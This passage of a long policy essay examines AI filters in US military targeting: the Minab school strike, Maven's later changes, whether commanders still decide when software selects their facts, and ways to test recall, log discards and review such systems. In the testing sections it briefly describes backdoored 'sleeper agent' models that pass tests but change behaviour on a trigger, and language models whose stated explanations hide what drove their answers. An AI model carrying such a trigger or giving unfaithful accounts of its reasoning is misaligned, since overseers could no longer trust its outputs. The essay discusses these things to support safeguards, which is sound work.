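Other lawyers found the war-crimes reasoning weak, including Rona (2026) in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more blunt in its title. An obvious difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which usually suggests an attack that isn't aimed at a particular target, while the mission itself found that the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen.

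Orenstein thinks prosecution under American military law is more realistic. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, and prosecutors needn't prove that anyone meant to hit a school. They would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to carry it out. Tying the failure to one person could be difficult because an analyst, several later reviewers, a database agency, targeting officers and senior commanders were all involved. If CNN's account is right, the commanders who set the alerts aside look like the clearest candidates.

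If targeting officers could see the result of the first hit in the minutes before they released the later missiles, the duty to suspend an unlawful attack applied to them. If they had programmed every missile in advance with no reassessment between strikes, Orenstein thinks this may itself have breached the duty of constant care. The phone calls from the school went to parents, and there is no sign that any US sensor or analyst picked them up in time.

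### Changes to Maven and to targeting procedures

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which credits Bloomberg for parts of its account. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity around targets, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

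The new re-review looks for facts that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Nobody can estimate the tool's recall without knowing how many targets it checked, how many of its flags were false and how many civilian sites it missed. Testers could first run it on the February data to see whether it flags the Minab school, although it should pass that test because its makers built it in response to the strike.

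Palantir built the re-review within months, apparently from existing techniques. This is also relevant to the legal argument because it suggests that a similar check could have been built before the war.

Two of the original weaknesses remain. First, Maven can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst agrees, someone still has to enter the change in MIDB, or the correction will stay in a separate system, as the 2019 remark did. Second, commanders can still override a flag. In February they had warnings but prioritized speed, so a better warning will help only if it is specific enough to be hard to dismiss or if the procedure requires someone to resolve it before the strike.

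## Whether a commander who sees only a filtered picture still decides

Central Command's changes to Maven leave the final approval of a strike with a person, as almost every policy on AI in war does. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that if an AI agent chose the facts on the commander's screen, the agent made most of the decision and the person's approval is "little more than window-dressing".

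### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic is concerned with agents built on language models that fuse data or analyse intelligence for lethal operations. Her argument rests on three premises:

- Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why forces strike one target and not another.
- An agent that does this work takes over initiative and interpretation from people.
- Human judgement counts only if it is a key part of the explanation of the outcome, and of its justification.

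If all three are true, a commander who approves a strike using data an agent selected hasn't exercised "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents for these tasks in the foreseeable future.

Initiative here includes deciding whether to consult a person, and interpretation means working out what an instruction or a piece of data means in context. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. The agent finds a little blue matching the hostage's clothing in images from three cameras, and names a probable truck. The commander sets the goal, but the agent decides to use colour to identify the truck. Davidovic argues that this transfers two kinds of authority: the right and duty to form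 beliefs that matter, and the power to make morally and legally important choices.

The standard for explanation is meant to be modest. A factor meets it if it is among the first factors people would mention when asked why things turned out as they did. A commander who gives the order is a cause of the strike, since it wouldn't have happened without the order, but Davidovic doesn't think being a cause is enough.

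She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen nearby and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the murder weapon. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. The officer's omission explains the charge far more than the prosecutor's signature does.

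### How much the selection determines

The premise about data fusion is partly empirical, so researchers could test it. They could show several commanders the same filtered picture, then show each commander pictures of one site produced by different filters. If commanders nearly always make the same decision when shown the same picture but change it when the filter changes, the filter explains most of the outcome. If they often make different decisions from the same picture, their own judgement explains a lot.

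Without such an experiment, the known cases support different answers. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" contributed little to the choice of targets. In Minab, an outdated record put the school on the list, but commanders also saw alerts and set them aside, so their choice is part of the explanation. The ground commander in Uruzgan held off once before ordering the strike. Davidovic's premise therefore seems most plausible for quick, routine approvals, which would be most approvals at 5,000 targets a day.

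Her prosecutor comparison is persuasive partly because it concerns an error. The missing alibi explains why the prosecutor charged an innocent person, but not why the prosecutor thought a resemblance and a common type of gun were enough to charge anyone. A more careful prosecutor might have asked where the suspect was that night. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of evidence favourable to the defendant that the police hold. The wide reading of "available" information would place much the same duty on commanders.

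Davidovic also gives two versions of her standard. In one passage human judgement must be "a key part" of the explanation, and in another it need only form "a part". A commander who sets the aim, rejects some targets and delays others easily meets the weaker version. The stronger version is hard to meet even without AI, because staff officers have always chosen nearly everything a commander sees. The argument works only if it uses the stronger version and gives a reason to treat an AI agent differently from human staff.

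### A staff officer and an agent

One reason is that a staff consists of people, so when an analyst drops a fact, human judgement still explains the outcome, even though it isn't the commander's. But this matters only if human filtering has some advantage over an agent's.

A commander can ask an analyst what they left out, and an analyst who remembers the charity's letter about the depot can mention it. A classifier can't answer that question, and although an agent can answer in plain English, its answer may not describe what drove its selection. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

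People can be just as unreliable about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, though none gave its position as a reason. A commander should therefore be cautious about explanations from both agents and analysts. An agent has one advantage, since software can log every search it ran and every file it opened, and nobody can produce such a log of what an analyst paid attention to.

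Analysts also have legal duties. An analyst who knowingly hides a clinic can face a court martial, but an AI agent can't be punished. These duties seem to offer only modest protection against carelessness, since several reviewers looked at the Minab school and left its label unchanged. They are more useful after a strike, because investigators have someone to question.

The most important difference between human analysts and an AI agent may be how their errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 targets include ten newly opened clinics, and that human analysts and an agent both miss 10% of clinics on average. Different analysts misjudge different sites, so the staff will probably miss about one of the ten. If the ten clinics look alike to the agent, it may miss none of them or all of them. If two people review every target and each independently misses 10% of clinics, both will miss only 1%, while a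 second copy of the same model might miss nearly everything the first one did. In practice, though, analysts' errors are only partly independent, and an engineer who finds a shared error in software can correct it everywhere at once.

These are differences of degree, and a force could narrow some of them by keeping logs, making a named officer responsible for the agent's settings, and using a different model for the second review. The differences justify more caution about agents than about analysts, but they don't show that a commander stops deciding once an agent does the filtering.

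### Whether the argument covers simpler filters

Davidovic's comparison involves a police officer rather than an AI, so it applies to any filter that drops decisive evidence. Her premise about initiative and interpretation is narrower. She thinks human control can still reduce risk in some older systems, such as object recognition on one-way attack drones.

At the depot, a person wrote the merging rule, so human judgement explains why the charity's record disappeared. But that person was probably not thinking about clinics and may have written the rule years earlier. Davidovic herself argues that human intent can be too remote from an outcome to count. If so, it may be here. A ranker trained on analysts' past clicks is even closer to an agent, because nobody decided that a new doorway should be ranked 340th.

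The argument therefore probably applies to many trained filters and some fixed rules, as well as to agents. The deciding factor seems to be whether a responsible person chose to exclude that kind of fact, and such a choice is least likely with agents.

### Three objections

Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent. She replies that an agent sets and changes its own sub-goals, so neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain a particular result. Her reply is convincing for single strikes but less so for a whole campaign. If testers found that an agent misses 30% of clinics and an official approved it anyway, that approval would be a large part of why the agent missed about 30% of clinics in the campaign.

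Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic accepts that true human oversight would satisfy at least some of those who call for human judgement. But she thinks an agent processes too much data too fast for anyone to follow, so another AI would have to supervise it. The humans would then be judging whether the agents perform well rather than whether a building is a lawful target, and they would need different training.

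Her reply is a good argument against supervising everything, but not against searching the unfiltered data on a random sample of targets. Someone who reads 200 items about one target's surroundings, at ten seconds each, takes about 33 minutes and is judging the target itself. Four people could do this each day for 50 of 5,000 targets, or 1%. People would then have judged those 50 strikes, and their checks might reveal what the agent tends to omit, but no one would have examined the unfiltered data on the other 4,950.

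The most common objection is that a human makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the prosecutor comparison, but how well it works depends on what the commander can do. A commander with 90 seconds and a summary is in roughly the same position as the prosecutor, while one who can open the raw sources, order another drone pass and refuse without penalty is in a much better position.

Davidovic recommends relying less on human approval as a safeguard, and more on new testing methods and on limits written into the agent's code rather than interpreted by a language model. She would also limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She doesn't propose a ban, which she considers unrealistic.

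### The case for seeing less

Admiral Cooper and other officers who defend these systems think they help commanders decide by filtering out irrelevant data. No commander has ever had complete information, and one who sees the most relevant tenth of the data may judge better than one who has to deal with all of it.

The arithmetic supports them. In the earlier example, 20 of the day's 20,000 items are legally relevant. A commander with one free hour can read 360 items. If they open items in random order, the expected number of relevant ones is 0.36, so on most days they will find none. If a filter cuts the pile to 2,000 items and keeps 18 of the relevant ones, they can expect to find about three in the same hour.

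The filter also does better on Davidovic's test of explanation. If the commander with the unsorted pile bombs the clinic, the main explanation is bad luck, because the charity's letter wasn't among the 360 items, and luck is no closer to human judgement than an agent's selection is.

This defence depends on what the filter treats as relevant, since a filter built to find threats can miss clinics. It also addresses only some of the reasons people want human judgement. Davidovic lists four: safety, tracing responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. A good filter could make strikes safer but leave no one able to explain why it omitted a fact. People who care mainly about preventing civilian deaths should prefer a commander who sees filtered information if that commander makes fewer mistakes in tests, but anyone who believes that a person must be able to answer for each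 death still has grounds to object.

### Cognitive agency

Davidovic's standard comes from ethics and policy, while Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, argue from existing law. They read IHL as already assuming that only humans can carry out the duties it places on states, and that those humans must exercise "cognitive agency" in doing so. They define this as a conscientious and intentional operation of mind, by one or more people with legal capacity to act for the state, that carries out the mental tasks a duty demands. They present both points as arguable. Because they focus on state responsibility, a breach wouldn't require a guilty individual.

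To apply the idea, lawyers have to break each duty into its mental tasks. Lewis and Sweeney begin doing so for the proportionality rule and for the detention of civilians. For the duty to verify targets, Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, offers a division into four parts:

- gathering information;
- assessing its reliability;
- deciding what the target is in law;
- picking out the actual person or object to attack.

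Sari writes about autonomous weapons and argues that people can't fully discharge the duty at the moment they switch one on, but the division is also useful for filters. A decision-support system does much of the gathering and some of the assessing, and leaves the legal classification to people. At the depot, software determined which source to trust when it merged the two records, so if the law requires a human to assess reliability, no human did.

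Lewis and Sweeney don't settle whether a commander who sees only a filtered picture still decides. They say that states may have to limit or even prohibit some uses of AI, but their approach doesn't specify how far people may rely on it. Instead, they ask states to say whether humans may use AI for one or more of the tasks involved in exercising cognitive agency, and under what conditions. Since "one or more" people can exercise that agency, a commander presumably needn't do every task alone.

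A commander who studies a filtered picture for 20 minutes, asks sensible questions and then approves a strike could satisfy this standard but fail Davidovic's. The answer may depend on what "conscientious" means. An officer who knows that software chose the evidence but never asks what it left out arguably isn't being conscientious.

### What the UN text covers

The December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, which Davidovic cites, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A group of government experts negotiated the draft under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The phrase was ambiguous from the start. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether it allowed people to exercise judgement indirectly, for instance before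 a weapon selects its target. The chair later moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing international humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

By summer 2026 the draft was more detailed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the components of human control and judgement in paragraph 36: oversight by a responsible chain of command; limits such as those on target type, area and duration; assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission; and a way to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that another paragraph required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

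The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgement. But Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on late changes, and the final version omits the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also omits references to design and development, the stages at which engineers set most filters. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement.

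The word order may also have changed. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In an unofficial United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption, Turkey's delegate refers to "control and human judgment", which could allow control by software. The delegate also stated Turkey's view that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and doesn't require constant direct human control. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

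The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the US, Russia and Israel. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

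None of this applies to an ordinary decision-support system. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the talks concern only weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. But the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Software sold as decision support could therefore meet the definition if it is connected to weapons and can fire them without approval, even if operators always approve each shot.

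The definition also excludes some attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explained this as a group that the personnel involved have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. But those personnel may have identified the formation from a picture that an agent assembled. The exception rests on the assumption that people made the choice, which Davidovic disputes.

She therefore can't rely on the Geneva text as law for data-fusion agents. She also cites guidance covering the whole life of an AI system, in which the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain warns about the erosion of human judgement in decisions to use force. That guidance isn't binding either. For now, the legal limits on approving a strike based on an agent's picture come mainly from existing duties, above all the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

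## What would justify trusting a filter

A commander who approves a strike after seeing nothing about civilians is assuming that the software would have shown any disqualifying fact in the force's data. The duty to verify targets makes evidence for that assumption important.

Trust is an attitude, here the belief that a filter passes on what matters. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a strike without checking other sources. Trustworthiness is a property of the filter that testers can measure, for instance by the share of relevant facts about clinics that it passes on. An officer can distrust the software and still rely on it because there are 5,000 targets and no time to check elsewhere. The artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" came to trust Maven without learning what it left out.

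People can also rely on software too little. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026, Carnegie Endowment) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the expected civilian harm was high. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the experiment found no automation bias. But the added detail did not necessarily give people a better reason to rely on the software, because a long, specific report on an ammunition depot can still omit a nearby clinic.

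Recall determines how much a commander can infer from a screen that shows no problem. Suppose 2% of target files contain a disqualifying fact. If the filter's recall for such facts is 0.9, a file for which the screen shows none still has about a 0.2% chance of containing one. If recall is 0.5, the chance is about 1%, and if recall is zero, it stays at 2%. The commander therefore needs an estimate of recall for the facts that protect civilians, measured on data similar to what the filter currently processes.

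### Planting known facts

Testers can estimate a filter's recall by planting relevant facts in the incoming data and counting how many reach the screen. A filter that misses 1% of such facts would still pass all 300 in a 300-fact test about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so a test of that size with no misses puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which approximates this bound after a test with no misses by dividing three by the number of trials.

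If the filter processes 5,000 target files a day and 2% contain a disqualifying fact, it has 100 chances a day to miss one. A 1% miss rate would mean one miss a day. To bring the upper bound down to one miss a month, testers would have to plant 9,000 facts, and the filter would have to let every one through. If the filter missed three of the original 300, the upper bound would rise to about 2.6%.

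The bound applies only to the mix of facts in the test. If only ten of the 300 facts concerned clinics, a filter that misses a quarter of clinics could still get a perfect score. Testers therefore need to plant enough facts of each important kind, including groups of weak signals that matter only together.

Planted test items also have to enter at the start of the chain. At the depot, a record labelled "clinic" would be an easy test, while a letter to the liaison office's mailbox would test whether anyone had connected the mailbox to the system. Outsiders such as aid workers should write some of the test items, because developers tend to think of cases they built the software to handle.

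Past mistakes are another good source of test cases. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) quotes a Maven team member who asserted that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if AI had been running on the drone's feed. Testers could check this by running the software on the recorded video, mixed with video of real threats, and seeing what operators do with the output.

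Testing a filter with planted facts can't rule out deliberate sabotage. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but change their behaviour when a particular trigger appears. If none of the 300 planted facts contains the trigger, a perfect score provides no evidence about how the filter will behave when the trigger appears.

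### Sampling what the filter discarded

Testers can also examine real items that the filter dropped. Lawyers do this in large lawsuits, where software selects the documents that one side must hand to the other. In an elusion test, they draw a random sample of the rejected documents and count how many are relevant.

If 3,000 sampled discards contain nothing relevant, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of all discards that are relevant. One million discards could therefore still contain about 1,000 relevant items. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant items the filter showed.

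When relevant items are rare, finding none in a sample of discarded items is weak evidence that a filter works well. The strict filter described earlier discards 19,782 items a day, or about a million in 50 days. Each day it shows the operator 18 relevant items and discards two, so over 50 days it would show 900 and discard 100. A sample of 3,000 discarded items would probably contain none of those 100. The testers could then say only that recall was at least 900 out of 1,900, or 47%, although it was really 90%.

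The test takes only ten minutes a day, though, for 60 items at ten seconds each. Testers would learn more from checking discards near approved targets, where a missed fact does the most damage. They should also read all the discards about one target together. A reviewer who sees "new opening, Hall 3" on its own would probably mark it irrelevant, as the ranking software did.

Sampling a filter's discards covers only what the system received. The analyst's 2019 remark about the Minab school was in a separate tool, so it presumably wouldn't have been among Maven's discards. A sample drawn after a strike can protect only people near later targets, whereas in a lawsuit a bad result can lead to a second search before the trial.

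### Conformal bounds on summaries

Conformal methods use past cases to set a filter's threshold so that it meets a chosen standard with a known probability. In 2025 Bruce Kuwahara and colleagues applied them to summaries in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*. For target files, a version of the method could work like this:

1. Staff mark the important sentences in 499 past files.
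2. Software gives every sentence a score for importance, and the summary keeps those above a threshold.
3. For each file, the software finds the highest threshold at which the summary still keeps 90% of the important sentences.
4. It sorts these 499 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 25th for all new files.

If a new file comes from the same source as the old ones, its limit is equally likely to fall in any of the ranking's 500 places. It has a 25 in 500 chance, or 5%, of falling below the chosen threshold, so the summary has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 90% of the important sentences.

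The guarantee holds even if the scoring model is poor, but a model that can't tell important sentences from trivial ones would need a threshold so low that the summary kept nearly everything, which brings back overload. The guarantee also covers only summaries that copy sentences from the source. If a language model then rewrites those sentences, it can again describe ambulances as "truck traffic".

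The 95% is also an average over all files. Of 5,000 files a day, 250 can fall short under the guarantee. Only 100 contain a disqualifying fact, so the summaries could fail on all of them and the guarantee would still hold. Staff can fix this by calibrating separately on files that contain such facts, if they have enough of those files. A summary can also meet the standard by including 90% of the important sentences and still omit the one about the clinic. A force could require 100% for sentences about protected sites, but the summaries would be longer.

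War is likely to break the assumption that new files resemble the old ones. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A threshold calibrated in clear weather would carry no guarantee in snow. Displacement can also break the assumption, for example when families move into an empty barracks that looks like every other barracks in the calibration files.

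An enemy can deliberately break the assumption. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list corrupted training data and spoofed sensor readings among the ways to mislead such a system. An enemy might also send hundreds of false reports of clinics until the staff raised the threshold to exclude them and lost the true reports too.

Frequent recalibration helps with gradual changes but takes a lot of labour. If each file has 200 items and a reader spends ten seconds on each item, one person needs about 35 working days to read 499 files. Between recalibrations, staff could watch for warning signs that are easier to check, such as a sudden shift in the distribution of scores, and treat the guarantee as suspended when one appears.

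Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that states may come to treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. A bound on omissions could be misused in this way. It can support the belief that the facts reached the commander, who must still decide what they mean in law.

### Checking one AI with another

A force could have a second AI look for what the first one missed. The share of facts that both miss is the first system's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the facts the first missed. As with human reviewers, two systems that each miss 10% of facts will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent. Testers therefore need to measure the second system's miss rate on the facts the first missed, not just its overall performance.

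A second system can miss many of the same facts as the first if both use the same data. Suppose 1,000 files each have a disqualifying fact and the first system misses 100 of them, 60 because nobody had entered the fact in the database that both systems read. The second system can then catch at most 40. If it catches 90% of those, 64 disqualifying facts are still missing, compared with ten if the two systems' errors were independent. A better second model could lower the 64 only to 60, while a recent satellite image might reveal many of those 60. At Minab, two AIs that both relied on the old database record could both have classified the school as a naval facility.

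Models can also make the same mistakes for other reasons, such as similar training. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using a different supplier for the second model may therefore help less than hoped. It should help more to give the second system the unfiltered data and a different task, such as finding reasons not to strike, and to hide the first system's conclusion from it.

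With two systems, testers can also estimate how many facts both missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the first system finds 90 protective facts, the second finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. If the systems' errors are independent, the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. The two lists together contain 98 facts, so about two are missing. But suppose there are really 100 facts, and the systems tend to miss the same ones, which raises the overlap to 78. The formula then gives about 92, which is also the number of facts on the combined lists, so the systems appear to have found everything when they have missed eight facts.

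A separate article in Just Security found no Pentagon programme dedicated to AI tools for civilian protection or compliance with the law of war. Maven's re-review function is a step in that direction, but anyone who wants to treat it as a second check needs to know which databases it shares with the software it checks.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of AP I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

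A filter isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so a state could argue that it needs no review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want decision-support systems legally reviewed as a "means or method of warfare". One objection is that radios, maps and staff handbooks could then need review too. A sensible limit would be to review any software that could, by omitting information, lead to an attack that nobody would otherwise have approved. That would include Maven, and probably the language model that writes the depot's daily entry.

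An Article 36 review could stop a force from adopting a filter that nobody had tested on hospitals. But such reviews suit software less well than missiles, because software keeps changing after the review. An operator who raises a threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, or disconnects a data source, has in effect made a different filter. The approval should therefore specify the settings and data sources it covers, and changes beyond them should trigger another review. Article 36 doesn't set a minimum recall or require states to publish their findings, so outsiders may never learn what standard a filter met.

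### Records of what the filter showed and withheld

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped to find targets. One strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

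For its investigation *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A military spokesperson replied that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose the target.

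A force that doesn't know which strikes involved AI can't compare them with the others. Nor can it sample discarded items if the software keeps no list of them. For each approved target, a useful log would record:

- the versions of the data and the model;
- the thresholds and, for an agent, its instructions and memory;
- every item that the software showed, merged or withheld, with its score;
- what the operator opened, and for how long.

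A log with a line of text for each of a day's 20,000 items would take up only a few megabytes. Secrecy is a stronger objection than storage, because a stolen log would show an enemy what the force can and can't see. That risk is a reason to guard the log closely, as forces already do with target folders.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep their reasoning in human-readable form. This could help investigators, but a log of a system's searches and the files it opened is more dependable evidence.

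### Tests with operators

Trust in a filter depends on the operator as well as the software, because a fact that reaches the screen protects nobody if the operator overlooks it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A force can test whether approval catches errors.

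Testers could give real targeting staff a queue of files, some with planted reasons not to strike, under normal time pressure. One group would use the filter, another would use the filter plus a separate search for civilians, and a third would work without software. The testers would count how often each group stops the strikes it should stop and how often it stops lawful ones. To reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 90% in the share of strikes correctly stopped, each group would need about 200 files with a planted reason, a modest number for a force that handles 5,000 targets a day.

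A one-off experiment can't show how people behave after six months of using nearly perfect software. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners see, and revealing each one after the screener has responded. A targeting headquarters could similarly insert false facts, such as a nonexistent clinic, into the information for planned strikes. This would keep people looking for facts that rarely appear, and it would produce a running estimate of what gets missed. The headquarters would have to exclude urgent strikes from the test, and the software would have to remove each false fact at once so that none stayed in the records.

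### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes supporters' promises that these systems will make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. If the promises are true, civilian deaths should eventually fall.

In November 2026 Airwars published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. In Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the group found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the figures:

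| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. With so few strikes, the increase from one in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

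Other changes could explain both increases. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, and The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the new rules allowed US forces to attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more contractors.

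These changes came roughly nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Limiting the comparison to the months after March 2017 would reduce this problem but leave even fewer strikes.

It is also unclear how much the software was used. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first version, so the "after" period includes strikes that Maven can't have influenced, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Even after US forces in Somalia found some uses for the software, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

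The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents it rates as fairly reported or that US forces have confirmed, and 244 to 407 if all local allegations are included. The US admits five deaths. The study's two periods alone add up to 104 deaths, more than Airwars' low figure of 91 for the whole campaign, so the study probably includes some weaker reports. Including them matters less for the comparison if reporting was equally good in both periods.

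Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The published article includes no response from the Pentagon. The figures neither establish that Maven caused the deaths nor support the claim that it saved lives.

One case shows why better detection doesn't necessarily protect civilians. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software detected the vehicle but didn't show that the people inside were civilians.

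Shereshevsky calls for rigorous empirical study of how these systems affect decisions in war, because theory alone can support both the hopeful and the alarming predictions. His second concern, which is relevant to Somalia, is that AI could produce many more lawful targets. In his example, human staff might identify 100 in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and until now limited capacity has prevented many such attacks. A filter with excellent recall could therefore make each strike safer and still be part of a campaign that kills more civilians. Researchers should measure total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

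Justifying trust in a filter would require data that the US has become less willing to publish. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025.

### What US law would require

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill for 2027 include related provisions. Readers can use Just Security's analysis to compare these proposals with the checks described here.

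| Check | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of recall | The Senate defence bill requires tests in realistic conditions; Senator Schiff's bill adds a realistic civilian presence | Which errors to count, and how many are acceptable |
| Sampling of discarded items | None | Everything |
| Checking by a second AI | None | Everything |
| Legal review | The Senate defence bill requires reviews during design and before use | How to treat later changes in settings |
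| Logs | Senator Kelly's bill would keep targeting records; Senator Gillibrand's requires audit mechanisms | Whether to record what the software withheld |
| Tests with operators | Senator Schiff's bill requires assessments of how people and software interact | Whether people notice missing facts |
| Evidence on outcomes | Both defence bills create systems for reporting AI incidents | Whether civilian harm counts as an incident |

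Incident reports do little to catch omissions, because staff can report only the failures they know about. Senator Slotkin's bill sets a more demanding standard. It would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained human's. The Senate defence bill drops the waiver, and presumably the standard with it.

Most of the provisions concern autonomous weapons or the final decision to use force. Just Security notes that AI used earlier, when staff develop and nominate targets, may not trigger them. A House provision comes closest to covering filters. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons to include AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, with requirements for testing and auditing. None of the Senate bills systematically requires that,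 before forces use an AI system, someone assess how it will affect civilians.

The House passed its version of the bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to open debate had failed a week earlier. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with the compromise text still to be negotiated.

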